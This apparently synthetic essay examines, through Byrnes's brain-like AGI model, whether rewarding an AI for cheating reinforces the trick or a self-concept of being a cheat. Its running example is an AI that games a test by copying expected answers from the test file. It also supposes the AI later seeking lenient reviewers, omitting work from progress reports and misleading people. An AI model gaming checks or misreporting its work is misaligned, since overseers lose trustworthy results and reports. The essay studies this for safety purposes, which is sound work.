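# Whether reward for cheating reinforces the act or the self-concept in brain-like AGI

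## Brain-like AGI, reward prediction errors and the question of credit

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system with the broad abilities of a human adult, whose learning and motivation work by algorithms like the brain's. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has developed the idea in the most detail. He expects such a system to use reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more inclined towards whatever led to the reward. What the system would come to want depends on how reward changes it, and Byrnes's account of that process is specific enough to apply to particular cases.

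Take a cheat. A programmer asks a brain-like AGI to write a function that converts dates from one format to another. A grading script will run twenty tests and issue a reward if all of them pass. The AGI gets stuck on leap years. Then it notices that it can open the file containing the tests, copies out the twenty expected answers, and writes a function that looks up those answers and is useless for any other date. All twenty tests pass, and the reward arrives. What has the AGI learned? There are at least three candidates:

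- This trick is good. Value lands on copying expected answers out of a test file.
- Getting a pass without earning it is good. Value lands on a broader kind of outcome, which the AGI could reach by many other tricks.
- Being an agent who cheats is good. Value lands on the AGI's self-concept, its own representation of what kind of agent it is.

The reward fits all three equally well, and they lead to different behavior only later. Suppose the next programmer locks the test file. An AGI that has learned to like the trick can no longer use it, so it does the work. An AGI that likes unearned passes looks for another way to get one, such as finding a lenient reviewer or leaving the missing part out of a progress report. An AGI that likes being a cheat might mislead someone even in casual conversation, where there is nothing to pass. Fixing the test file is easy, but it wouldn't remove a self-concept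 the AGI valued, which would carry over to every task it took on.

One reward could reinforce all of these lessons in different amounts. The question is how credit assignment, the process that determines which active concepts gain or lose value, would divide the reward between narrow credit (for the specific trick) and self-concept credit (for being a certain kind of agent).

Byrnes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, defines reward hacking as getting a high reward by strategies that whoever set up the reward did not want, and copying the answers is a clear example. But the grading script doesn't specify what the programmer wanted, so the reward doesn't indicate that the AGI cheated. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes argues that no principled line separates a clever solution nobody had thought of from a loophole in the specification, and that a system able to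 find one can find both. If the AGI learns anything about cheating as such, it has to get the idea from its own understanding of what it did.

### The parts of the model

Byrnes thinks the human brain runs a "yet-to-be-invented" variation on model-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner plans using a model of the world. His version has four main parts.

The world-model is a huge web of learned concepts that the system uses to predict what will happen next. The system can build it without any reward, by updating it whenever a prediction turns out wrong. The concepts have no labels that a programmer could read. They cover the system itself as well as its surroundings, so an AGI's world-model might include "leap year", "test file" and "the sort of work I do".

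A second part, the Thought Generator, combines these concepts into thoughts. Byrnes uses "thought" for whatever combination of concepts is active at one moment, including perceptions, memories and plans. "I'm going to open the test file" is a thought, and if it stays active, it starts to drive behavior. Incoming information limits which thoughts the Thought Generator can form, so an AGI looking at a failed test can imagine that the test passed but can't choose to see a pass.

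Each thought then goes to a bank of Thought Assessors, which are learned predictors that each forecast a single signal from the hard-coded part of the system. A human brain may have hundreds or thousands of them. One might forecast a sweet taste and another tears. The assessor that matters most for the cheat case forecasts valence, meaning how good or bad the thought seems overall. Byrnes calls its output the "valence guess". In reinforcement learning, this assessor is called the value function, or critic.

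The hard-coded part is the Steering Subsystem. In animals, Byrnes places it in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its rules come from the genome. In an AGI, it would be ordinary source code with what he describes as a slot for whatever reward function the programmers choose. It has no concept of dates or honesty. It takes in the assessors' scores along with crude information of its own (pain and hunger in an animal, the grading script's result in the AGI) and sends back the actual valence. Without strong evidence of its own, it returns the valence guess unchanged, but when something good or bad happens, its circuitry overrides the guess. A thought with positive valence continues, while one with negative valence is discarded and the Thought Generator produces another.

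In the cheating case, the idea of opening the test file might persist for several minutes without reward, because its valence guess is mildly positive and nothing overrides that guess. The override comes once the tests pass and the grading script reports success.

Byrnes traces every desire, including desires for friendship and justice, back to this hard-coded part. He gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that learns a model of its game and plans with it. If someone permanently set MuZero's reward to zero, it would produce random outputs forever and would not start pursuing a cause.

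### The error that drives learning

Learning in this kind of system depends on surprise. The usual measure is the temporal-difference error, a standard form of the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation just before the update, which in a brain-like system includes the current thought, and s′ is the situation just after. V(s) and V(s′) are the value function's outputs for those situations, and r is the reward that arrives between them. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later value count for less than immediate reward. The error δ is the reward received plus the discounted new value estimate, minus the previous estimate.

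Suppose that as the AGI submits its code the value function outputs 0.3, because earlier attempts at such tasks mostly failed. The reward is 1, the task then ends so that V(s′) is 0, and γ is 0.9:

δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.3 = 0.7

A positive error raises the value of what the AGI was thinking. If the value function had already output 1, the error would have been zero and the AGI would have learned nothing from this reward. If the tests had failed and the AGI had received no reward, the error would have been −0.3.

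Textbook value functions estimate the discounted sum of all future rewards, but Byrnes thinks the brain's valence guess is closer to a forecast of the next override, whenever it comes. His evidence is that a stubbed toe that hurt for forty seconds does not seem, five minutes later, twice as bad as one that hurt for twenty. When a task has a single reward at the end, the two versions agree apart from the discounting, so the textbook formula is good enough for analyzing the cheating case.

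The formula gives a single number, 0.7, and a separate rule has to divide it among the parts of the thought it acts on. Those parts included the test file, the copied answers, the prospect of a pass and possibly some idea of what sort of agent does this.

### One bite of cake

Byrnes uses the example of eating prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. Before his first bite, he would have said, and believed, that the cake would be very good, but his Thought Assessors predicted only a mild reaction. When he tasted it, hard-wired circuits in his brainstem responded strongly. Because the predictions had been too low, correction signals updated the assessors. From then on, whenever the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta" became active in his world-model, the valence guess went up.

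The gap between what a person believes about a reward and what their value function forecasts is central to Byrnes's model. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and although he is quite sure it would produce intense feelings, the thought of taking it barely moves him. Reading about a reward changes the value function much less than receiving one does, which is why people get addicted to cocaine by using it. Similarly, a brain-like AGI could know from its first day that copying the expected answers earns a pass, yet feel little pull towards copying them until it had tried it and received the reward.

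Once the concept has value, the system starts to plan. An idle thought about the cake is slightly attractive, a possible plan for getting some is more attractive, a firm decision is more attractive still, and being about to take a bite is the most attractive. Since the Thought Generator keeps whatever raises valence, the system tends to move from idle thoughts to actions such as phoning the bakery. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how the brain marks a plan as more real than a daydream. An earlier version of his account relied mainly on how strongly the concept was activated. A reader objected that a vivid fantasy of eating cake activates "eating cake" more than looking up a cash machine does, though the cash machine may be the step that gets you the cake. Byrnes rewrote the passage, and now says only that there must be some signal for the difference and that the assessors learn to use it.

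Suppose, in the same example, that you need to order the cake for next week but feel sick today, so any thought that leads towards eating is unpleasant. Byrnes suggests that you might still place the order by thinking of yourself as the kind of person who has foresight and makes sensible decisions. That thought has its own valence, which can be enough to carry the plan through. So in this model a self-concept can have value and can change a decision, but the example doesn't show whether a reward for cheating would give value to a self-concept.

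### Why value attaches to concepts

People can't like a pattern they have never conceived of. They might enjoy it when they encounter it, and the reward might then teach them to like it, but until their world-model contains the pattern, value has nothing to attach to and they can't plan for more of it. For example, a person doesn't already like their boyfriend a year before learning that he exists. In Byrnes's model, this holds for all desires. Their objects are learned concepts, and raw events matter only through the concepts the system uses to think about them.

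How much someone values an event depends on how they think about it. The same person can like golf when thinking about it one way and dislike it when thinking about it another way. In the cheating case, the raw event is a file read, some typing and a number from a grading script. One AGI might have thought of this as "copying the answers", another as "getting away with it", and a third as "reading the requirements closely". On Byrnes's model, the same reward for the same keystrokes could leave these three systems wanting different things. An AGI with no concept of itself as a cheat could not come to value being one until it formed that concept.

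### How this differs from a language model

Most of what people know about AI and cheating comes from language models, which acquire their behavior differently from a brain-like AGI. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of human text, and then have it output its own predictions. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), stresses how strange this way of producing behavior is. A mind with no social instincts that watches a man join a queue for ice cream learns where the queue leads, but it will join only if it already wants ice cream. A language model can produce the action without first wanting ice cream, because it has learned to predict the action. It picks up human-like desires and beliefs along with the behavior it imitates, in one set of weights. A brain-like AGI would learn beliefs and desires separately, with prediction errors training its world-model and reward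 prediction errors training its value function. It could therefore understand cheating without being drawn to it or put off by it.

Byrnes attributes 99 percent of language models' competence to imitation, though he admits that his figures are partly made up and that more reinforcement learning could change this. A commenter on his *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) replied that reinforcement learning already takes up a growing part of language-model training. That seems right, and it means that language models differ in degree from systems that learn mainly by reinforcement. The essay's main claim is about systems that rely most on reinforcement learning and search for whatever gets reward. Byrnes expects these systems to turn an intended lesson like "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

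The two kinds of system also differ in when they learn. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, and it keeps what it learns on the job only as text in its context. Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that no amount of such text can replace changes to the weights, just as no set of notes would give a fifteen-year-old twenty years' experience in a field. Several commenters disagreed, one of them because a model can write explanations for itself and build on them later. Whoever is right, the cheat case depends on the value function still being open to change during ordinary work. A language model that cheats for a customer normally gets no reward for it, as Byrnes points out, so its weights don't change. A brain-like AGI that gets away with cheating may want something slightly different afterwards.

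### How firm the model is

Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in five to twenty-five years, "or I guess maybe more", or maybe less. His picture of the brain is also a hypothesis, which a sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls "far from validated in its details" while pointing to some findings that fit. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are found in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes puts most of the innate machinery. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how close a sung note comes to the remembered song of a tutor, so a brain can evidently compute a teaching signal from an internal comparison. Neither finding helps determine which concepts get credit for a reward.

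According to the same essay, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel reward prediction errors, although some neuroscientists dispute that dopamine works this way. The dispute matters less for the AGI itself, since programmers could write the temporal-difference error into its code whatever dopamine does. It matters more when researchers use animal and human experiments as evidence about what such a system would learn from being rewarded for cheating.

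## How one reward changes the value of many thoughts

Byrnes gives a first approximation of credit assignment: "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit." A thought is a combination of concepts, so crediting the thought credits every concept in it. When the date-conversion AGI passes its twenty tests, copying the answers gains value, and so does whatever else it was thinking about at the time.

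People can't choose which thoughts a reward leads them to value more. Someone who is pleasantly surprised to win a prize may come to value hard work, or the lucky underwear they had on. Byrnes attributes this to a "dumb algorithm in the brain". An AGI running the same algorithm couldn't choose to credit a reward to the act of cheating alone.

The words "right now" look like a problem, because the AGI copies the answers some time before the reward arrives. Byrnes's reply is that concepts can last. "I'm getting lunch" is active in your mind on the bus to the restaurant and still active when you bite into the sandwich, so you can learn in a single trip that it predicts food. "I'm passing this by copying the answers" could likewise stay active from the moment the AGI opens the file until the grading script reports success. (Byrnes adds some fine print about timing and wiring, which affects which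 concepts count as active.)

### From the rule to a formula

The rule follows from supervised learning, in which a predictor adjusts itself to shrink its error. The simplest version is a value function that adds up contributions from the active concepts:

V = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ lists how active each concept is, from 0 to 1, and w lists how much value each concept carries. Gradient descent, the standard way to train such a predictor, changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the squared error ½δ². Raising wᵢ slightly raises V by φᵢ times as much, so the update is

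Δw = αδφ

where the learning rate α sets the size of the step. A concept with zero activity had no influence on the guess. Changing its weight wouldn't have improved the guess, so it gets no credit. A half-active concept gets half as much as a fully active one.

Now take some other thought, φ′, which the AGI might have next week. Its value is w·φ′, so the update changes that value by

αδ(φ·φ′)

The last factor is the overlap between the two thoughts, which is calculated by multiplying each concept's activity in one thought by its activity in the other and adding up the results. If the thoughts share no concepts, the overlap is zero and rewarding one thought doesn't change the value of the other, φ′. Otherwise the reward also changes the value of φ′, and the change is larger the more the thoughts share.

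### The cheat in numbers

Suppose the three candidates for credit are all active when the tests pass: the trick (T), the unearned pass (R) and the self-concept of being an agent who cheats (S).

Suppose the trick is fully active and the other two are half active, so φ = (1, 0.5, 0.5). These activities are made up, since no brain-like AGI exists to measure. Suppose also that all the weights start at zero, which makes the initial guess 0 and the error δ = 1, and that α is 0.1. The weight for T then rises by 0.1, and the weights for R and S each rise by 0.05.

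| Later thought | Activity of T, R, S | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the trick | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 |
| A different cheat, such as finding a lenient reviewer | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.05 |
| A misdeed that shares only the self-concept, such as misleading someone in conversation | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.025 |

So one reward for one trick makes all three thoughts more attractive. The different cheat gains a third as much value as the trick, and the misdeed in conversation gains a sixth as much, although the AGI has never tried either. (With the earlier error of 0.7, every gain would be 30 percent smaller, so the ratio would stay the same.) If the programmer instead catches and punishes the AGI, and the error is −1, all three thoughts lose value in the same 6 : 2 : 1 ratio.

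The AGI's thought would involve far more than three concepts. It was also thinking about leap years, the text editor and perhaps the programmer, and each of these would get some credit for the reward. Honest work on date formats would also become a little more attractive, because it shares concepts with the rewarded thought.

### Repetition does not narrow the credit

In this model, the self-concept keeps some of the credit even as the AGI cheats repeatedly and learns what actually earns the reward.

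After one reward, the thought is worth 0.15, so the next error is 0.85. Each repetition closes 15 percent of the remaining gap. The thought is worth about 0.80 after ten repetitions and about 0.96 after twenty, and learning stops as V approaches 1. Each update adds a multiple of the same list, (1, 0.5, 0.5), so the weights keep their 2 : 1 : 1 ratio and end up at (0.667, 0.333, 0.333). At that point the different cheat is worth 0.333 and the misdeed that shares only the self-concept is worth 0.167.

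The AGI can't tell the three concepts apart here, because they always occur together in the same proportions. More of the same experience can't change the weights, but experience in which the concepts occur separately or in different proportions could, because the concepts would then compete to predict the reward.

The trick also gains value of its own. The thought (1, 0, 0), copying answers with no prospect of passing, is now worth 0.667. Byrnes describes a similar experience with his first smartphone. At first he took it out only as part of a plan to check Twitter. After a while, credit assignment had attached value to reaching for the phone, and he would pull it out without knowing why.

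Suppose the AGI starts out disliking the idea of being a cheat, so S has a starting weight of −0.5. T starts at 0.4 because the trick resembles harmless shortcuts that have led to reward before. The whole thought then starts with a value of 0.15, just high enough for the AGI to keep it. If the AGI repeats the trick until V = 1, the weights settle at (0.967, 0.283, −0.217). The AGI still dislikes being a cheat, but less than half as much as before.

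### How much the self-concept takes

The 0.5 for S was arbitrary, and the answer depends heavily on it. The next table varies the activity of S during the rewarded thought while keeping T at 1 and R at 0.5. All weights start at zero, and the table shows the values once V has reached 1. The two later thoughts are the same as before.

| Activity of S | Final weights on T, R, S | Share of the trick's value due to S | Different cheat | Misdeed sharing only S |
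|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800, 0.400, 0 | 0% | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.794, 0.397, 0.079 | 0.8% | 0.238 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.667, 0.333, 0.333 | 17% | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.444, 0.222, 0.444 | 44% | 0.333 | 0.222 |

If the self-concept S is only faintly active, it contributes disproportionately little to the trick's value, because its activity scales both the weight it gains and the amount that weight adds when the thought recurs. At an activity of 0.1, S accounts for under 1 percent of that value.

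In the top row, S is completely inactive, but the different cheat is still worth 0.2 because it shares the unearned pass. So if an AGI moves on from copying answers to finding lenient reviewers, that doesn't show that it values being a cheat. The better test is a misdeed that can't lead to a pass, since only credit on S makes that attractive.

In this model, the reward's effect is therefore divided among the thoughts that were active, so it can reinforce both the act and the self-concept. The self-concept gets no share only if it was entirely inactive, and it gets the full effect only if nothing else was active, which is hard to imagine during a programming task.

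Byrnes's remarks suggest a modest share. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, he writes that a plan gets a boost when it fits a person's picture of themselves as honest and conscientious, but "only on the margin", because other aspects of the plan are often more salient. He expects the self-image to be more salient when people talk about their values, since speaking involves thinking about how the listener will react. By that reasoning, S would be less salient while the AGI copies answers than while it tells the programmer how the work went.

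### Is value really a sum over concepts?

This arithmetic assumes that value adds up across concepts, which is roughly what Byrnes proposes in the same essay. He suggests that the valence of imagining a teddy bear on your bed is something like a weighted average of your valences for that bear, teddy bears in general, things on your bed and fuzzy things.

One obvious counterexample is the thought "I'm gonna avoid traffic", which has to involve traffic somehow, yet appeals to you more the more you hate traffic. Byrnes rewrote his answer to this kind of case in June 2026, and now limits the claim to the valence guess, which an innate drive can override. He supposes that you are mostly picturing clear roads, but says he is unsure of the details. A commenter had complained earlier that he was inventing concepts after the fact to keep the sum working. Byrnes conceded that he hadn't justified the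 claim, but said he would bet on some weaker version of it.

The complaint has some force in the cheat case. "I'm not going to cheat this time" involves the idea of cheating. If that thought activates S, then under a strict sum, credit on S also makes the honest resolution more attractive, which seems wrong. The problem goes away if the resolution instead activates a separate concept in the AGI's world-model for being an honest agent. But then the spillover depends on how the world-model divides up concepts, which can't be derived from the formula.

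Value can also move between thoughts that merely follow one another. Byrnes gives the example of flipping between "I'm keeping my New Year's resolution" and "the gym is loud and cold" until the resolution itself becomes somewhat unpleasant to think about. Suppose that, after many repetitions of the trick, the AGI has the thought of being an agent who cheats, at an activity of 0.5. That thought is worth 0.167 and reminds the AGI of the trick, which is worth 1. With γ = 0.9 and no new reward, the temporal-difference error is 0.9 × 1 − 0.167 = 0.733, and the weight on S rises by another 0.037. The self-concept can therefore keep gaining value after the rewards have stopped, if the AGI tends to recall the thoughts in that order.

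### A test in mazes

The closest thing to an experimental check comes from very simple agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 neural networks to navigate small mazes to an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Many of the agents then had a second round of training with a different object. After training, every agent was tested in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs, to see which object it went for. As with the cheat, one reward could have reinforced more than one thing. An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross might have learned to value red things, crosses or both.

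Brown and Young modeled the value of an object as a sum over its features. If an agent starts from zero and trains until its goal is worth some target amount, then in their model another object φ′ ends up worth

target × (φ·φ′) / (φ·φ)

provided that all features are equally easy to learn and don't interfere with each other. With a target of 1, this is the calculation from the cheat example: 0.5/1.5 = 0.333 for the different cheat and 0.25/1.5 = 0.167 for the misdeed that shares only the self-concept.

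The real agents didn't treat all features equally, so the full model includes a table of how readily each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. Shape generally counted for more than color. The fitted numbers imply that, for an agent trained from zero on a black cross, about 87 percent of the goal's value would come from its shape and 13 percent from its color, although both features were fully present every time. A concept's share of the credit therefore depends on how readily it gains value as well as on how active it is.

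The model predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, using one set of 57 fitted numbers for all the agents. One alternative gave separate values to pairs of features, but it also left out how training on one feature changes the value of another. They note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, a 1972 account of animal conditioning in which all the cues present share one prediction error.

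They also found that values from the first round of training survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. The linear rule predicts this, because a concept's value doesn't change while the concept is inactive. For the cheating AGI, this would mean that a month of honest, well-rewarded work need not remove the value attached to being a cheat, if the thought of being one never comes up in that time.

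This is decent support for the overlap formula as a description of how learned goals spread, but weaker support for any claim about self-concepts. The agents were all one type of network in one type of maze, and the features were colors and shapes on a screen. The training method also adjusted the agents' choices directly, whereas Byrnes's account relies on a learned value function to evaluate each thought.

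### What changes in a deep network

Programmers might build the value function as a deep network, with several layers between the concepts and the final number. It would then have no single weight for "being an agent who cheats". For small updates, the change in the value of another thought becomes approximately

αδ ∇V(φ)·∇V(φ′)

where the gradient ∇V(φ) lists how much the value of φ would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly. In the linear case the gradient is just φ, which gives back the earlier formula. In a deep network, two thoughts affect each other to the extent that they depend on the same parameters in the same way.

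Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) call this overlap of gradients interference in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*. Too much interference can make learning unstable, and finding the best amount is an open problem, according to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022). But *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes interference as necessary for generalizing to new observations, since an update that changed nothing elsewhere would be useless in any new situation. Programmers therefore couldn't protect the self-concept by eliminating all interference.

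The spillover might be small. When Bengio and his coauthors trained networks on Atari games with temporal-difference learning, each update affected neighboring moments of play less than a tenth as much as it did when the networks learned by ordinary regression. The networks tended to memorize, and the researchers suspect the cause is bootstrapping, in which a network learns from its own next prediction. That makes the finding harder to apply to the cheat, because the task ends with the reward and there is no next prediction to learn from. Their networks also learned from pixels, while Byrnes's value function receives concepts that the world-model has already formed.

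A deep network can also learn combinations of features, and these can take some of the credit. Suppose the example has a fourth feature, active at 1 only when the trick, the unearned pass and the self-concept occur together. After enough repetitions, the weights are (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4). The different cheat is now worth 0.2 instead of 0.333, and the misdeed that shares only the self-concept is worth 0.1 instead of 0.167, because part of the value is now tied to the exact combination that was rewarded.

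Gradients can also link things that look unrelated. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied language models already fine-tuned on insecure code. They compared the gradients of each model's harmful non-coding answers with those of a random insecure-code example and a random secure-code example. The insecure-code example's gradients were closer 86.5 percent of the time in one model and 60.4 percent in another, where chance would be 50 percent.

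### Features that are easy to read

Deep networks also tend to favor whatever is easiest to extract from their input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the right answer from how available it is, meaning how easily the network can extract it. They built datasets with two features and varied both properties. In one setup, a "core" feature was right 90 percent of the time and a "shortcut" feature 85 percent, but the shortcut was 64 times stronger in the input. Networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and adding layers increased this excess reliance.

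Linear models showed almost no such bias, whereas in the table above, a more active self-concept took a larger share of the credit in a linear value function. The results differ because the data differ. Hermann and colleagues trained on 3,200 varied examples in which the two features sometimes disagreed, and a linear model can use those disagreements to learn how much weight to give each feature, but an AGI repeating a single cheat gets no examples of this kind.

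How quickly a network learns each feature also matters. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, split what a network learns into separate components and show that the error in each one shrinks like e^(−ηλt). Here η is the learning rate, t is the training time, and λ is calculated from the overlaps between the gradients of the training examples. By the time ηt = 1, a component with λ = 4 has about 2 percent of its error left, while one with λ = 1 still has 37 percent. Shortcuts that most of the training examples share have large λ. In one of their datasets, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear against water, and networks learn the background quickly. Such features also keep an outsized influence after training. Lim and colleagues proved this for linear networks and found similar behavior in more complex ones.

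How easily a network can read a feature may be largely settled before the reward comes. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that when developers fine-tune a language model, the pattern of gradient overlaps stays very stable in direction, so training mostly amplifies features the model already had. If a brain-like value function behaved similarly, the effect of rewarding a cheat would depend heavily on what the function could read from the AGI's thoughts before the first cheat.

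Nobody knows how available the feature "being an agent who cheats" would be. It would presumably be hard to extract for a network that starts from raw input, because inferring character from file reads and keystrokes takes many steps, so the specific trick would get most of the credit. But in Byrnes's design, the world-model makes that inference. If it has formed the self-concept and the self-concept is active, the value function receives it as an input alongside "test file". A sizable share of the credit going to the self-concept is therefore more plausible in a brain-like AGI than the experiments on shortcut learning would suggest.

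## What a self-concept is in a learning agent

The letter S has stood for the AGI's concept of itself as an agent who cheats, as though it were obvious what such a concept is. But "self" can mean at least four things here:

- The sense of being the one who acts.
- A trait concept, such as "I am someone who cheats".
- A self-image, meaning how the AGI would look to an observer it admires.
- Stored facts about past conduct, such as "on Tuesday I copied twenty answers out of a test file".

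S is the trait concept, and self-concept credit is credit assigned to S. Reward could also assign credit to the sense of acting, the self-image or the stored facts, and the results would be different.

### The one who acts

Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who study experience from the first-person point of view, hold that a basic self-consciousness comes with every experience, such as seeing something, remembering something or feeling thirsty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* calls this self-consciousness prereflective and distinguishes it from using the word "I" or telling a story about your own life.

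Whether an AGI would have experiences is a separate question, but suppose every one of its thoughts contained a feature like this, always fully active. The feature would get credit for the cheat. With the earlier learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 1, its weight would rise by 0.1, and so would the value of every thought the AGI could have, including thoughts of honest work. This would give cheating no advantage. The AGI might persist a little longer with mediocre ideas, since Byrnes's model discards only thoughts with negative valence. But whenever such an idea failed, the resulting negative error would bring the weight back down.

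Byrnes describes something less constant, which he calls the Active Self: the concept of an entity in the mind that wants things, makes decisions and causes deliberate acts. In *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Homunculus*, he argues that people learn it much as they learn that other people want things. If you watch someone drink coffee, you can't predict exactly how their arm will move, but you can predict that they will take a sip, so you see them as wanting the coffee. A toddler's own mind shows the same pattern, because its plans are surprising but their results are predictable, and the toddler's world-model comes to include an inner agent as the cause. Byrnes thinks that nothing in the brain corresponds to this agent, and that the concept has no more of a role in the basic learning algorithm than "Taylor Swift" or "lithium ion battery".

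The Active Self doesn't seem to cause everything a person does. Byrnes imagines trying to quit smoking, then emptying his dad's bag, taking the cigarette from the bottom and putting everything back. Although this takes skill and several planned steps, he might say he did it "unthinkingly". He thinks "unreflectively" would be more accurate, because the thought of himself getting the cigarette never came up. An AGI could copy twenty test answers in the same way, without involving the Active Self. If it copied them deliberately, the Active Self would get some credit, but it is just as active in deliberate honest work, so this credit wouldn't favor cheating over honest work.

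### Traits, appearances and records

A trait concept matters for spillover because it summarizes how an agent behaves across many situations. Copying test answers and misleading someone in conversation involve different tricks, and misleading someone doesn't lead to an unearned pass, but the AGI could see both as things that a cheat does.

A self-image also needs an observer. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes contrasts the feeling of pain in your knee with the thought of yourself as having an injured knee, especially as seen from the outside. He thinks people's thoughts about themselves are strongly linked to how they look to others, so these thoughts tend to feel good when they fit what the person's friends and idols admire. He attributes this to an innate reward that he calls Approval Reward. It also matters who the observer is, since thirteen-year-olds, he says, copy the norms of seventeen-year-olds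 and ignore those of forty-year-olds.

So an AGI's trait concept could stay the same while its self-image changed completely. It might think "I am someone who cheats" while picturing either a disappointed programmer or an impressed hacker. You could test whether the trait concept or the self-image had gained value by changing whose opinion the AGI has in mind. This should affect the appeal of cheating much more if the self-image had gained the value.

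Stored facts are more specific. The AGI can remember what it did on Tuesday without drawing any conclusion about its character, and the memory has no effect until something brings it to mind. In *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes suggests that someone with dissociative identity disorder, who switches between separate identities, might make a promise as one identity and fail to keep it as another, because the memory of the promise is associated with the identity that made it. If the AGI doesn't recall Tuesday's cheat while it works on Thursday, that memory gets no credit for Thursday's reward. But the AGI can use its memories as evidence of what kind of agent it is.

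### Believing it and wanting it

An AGI could come to believe that it is a cheat, a belief its world-model learns from the AGI's own behavior. It could also learn that being a cheat is good, which is a desire that the value function learns from reward prediction errors.

Self-perception theory, proposed by the psychologist Daryl Bem, describes how an agent could arrive at the belief. Bem proposed that when people have no firm attitude to begin with and their feelings are ambiguous, they often work out their attitude as an onlooker would, by observing their behavior and asking what would explain it. In one of his studies, people listened to a recording of a man praising a tedious task. Those who were told he had been paid one dollar to praise it rated his enjoyment of the task higher than those who were told he had been paid twenty. Participants in the original experiment had shown the same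 pattern when they reported their own enjoyment.

A man's enthusiasm is weaker evidence of what he likes if he is paid a lot for it, because the payment explains the enthusiasm. The encyclopedia entry *Self-Perception Theory* describes people making the same inference about themselves. When they get external rewards for something they already enjoy, they conclude that they must be doing it for the reward. An AGI that reasoned this way could attribute its copying to the pressure to pass the tests and conclude little about its own character.

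Some made-up numbers show how this differs from learning a value. Suppose the AGI's world-model gives a 20 percent probability to "I am someone who cheats". It expects a cheat who gets stuck to copy the answers 60 percent of the time, and an honest agent to do so 10 percent of the time. When the AGI observes itself copying them, the probability becomes

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

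If the pressure to pass was so strong that even an honest agent would have copied the answers half the time, the probability rises only to 0.23.

The reward prediction error δ doesn't appear in this calculation. If the grading script crashes and no reward arrives, the AGI still becomes 60 percent confident that it is a cheat. But its value function had predicted some reward, so δ is negative and every active concept loses value, including S if it was active. An unexpectedly large reward would raise the value of S without making the AGI any more certain that it cheats.

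The AGI's conclusion may also depend on where its attention is. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers explained a person's behavior by inner motivation when they focused on the person, and by outside inducements when they focused on the situation. They argue that people's judgments of themselves depend on attention in the same way. An AGI absorbed in leap years and test results might therefore conclude that the task required a pass, while one that was thinking about itself might conclude that it likes getting away with things.

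Cognitive dissonance theory, a rival to Bem's theory, says that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. An experiment by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper favored dissonance. That result matters less for the AGI than for people, because the AGI would have this discomfort only if something in its reward function produced it. A world-model that infers other people's traits from their behavior can infer the AGI's own traits in the same way.

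Belief and desire can occur in any combination:

| | Likes the idea of being a cheat | Doesn't like the idea |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes it is a cheat** | It remembers copying the answers, enjoys being that sort of agent and looks for more chances. | It remembers copying the answers and finds the thought unpleasant, but may do it again. |
| **Doesn't believe it is a cheat** | It has always worked honestly, but the idea of being a clever rogue attracts it. | It works honestly, and being a cheat has no appeal. |

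An honest AGI could want to be a rogue, just as people often want to be something they are not. Someone who has never run a mile can love the idea of being a runner. Credit assignment requires only that a concept be active when reward arrives, so an AGI could come to value being a rogue by imagining itself as one when it was rewarded for something else.

An AGI that knows it cheats and dislikes that fact is like a smoker who is trying to quit. In the earlier example, S started with a weight of −0.5, and many rewards for the trick raised it only to −0.217. By then the AGI could have been certain that it was a cheat while still disliking the idea.

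Beliefs can still affect desires. Byrnes argues that self-models influence motivation through associations between concepts. For example, the idea of driving to the beach may be appealing until it makes you think of sitting in traffic. Likewise, if an AGI already dislikes cheats, learning that copying answers counts as cheating should make copying less appealing. Believing that it is a cheat could also increase self-concept credit, because the AGI is then more likely to think of itself as a cheat while copying, which would make S more active when the reward arrives.

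### How a valued self-concept changes a decision

The earlier example of ordering a cake while nauseous shows what a valued self-concept could do. When you pick up the phone, your Thought Assessors predict, weakly but noticeably, that this will lead to eating. The Steering Subsystem has direct information that you feel sick, so it responds with negative valence.

The valence guess for getting the cake might be high enough to outweigh the nausea. If it isn't, you can think of yourself as a person with foresight. The assessors respond differently to this thought, and the Steering Subsystem may give it high valence. The self-concept then gives you something attractive to think about now, a week before the cake arrives, even though the cake and the nausea are unchanged.

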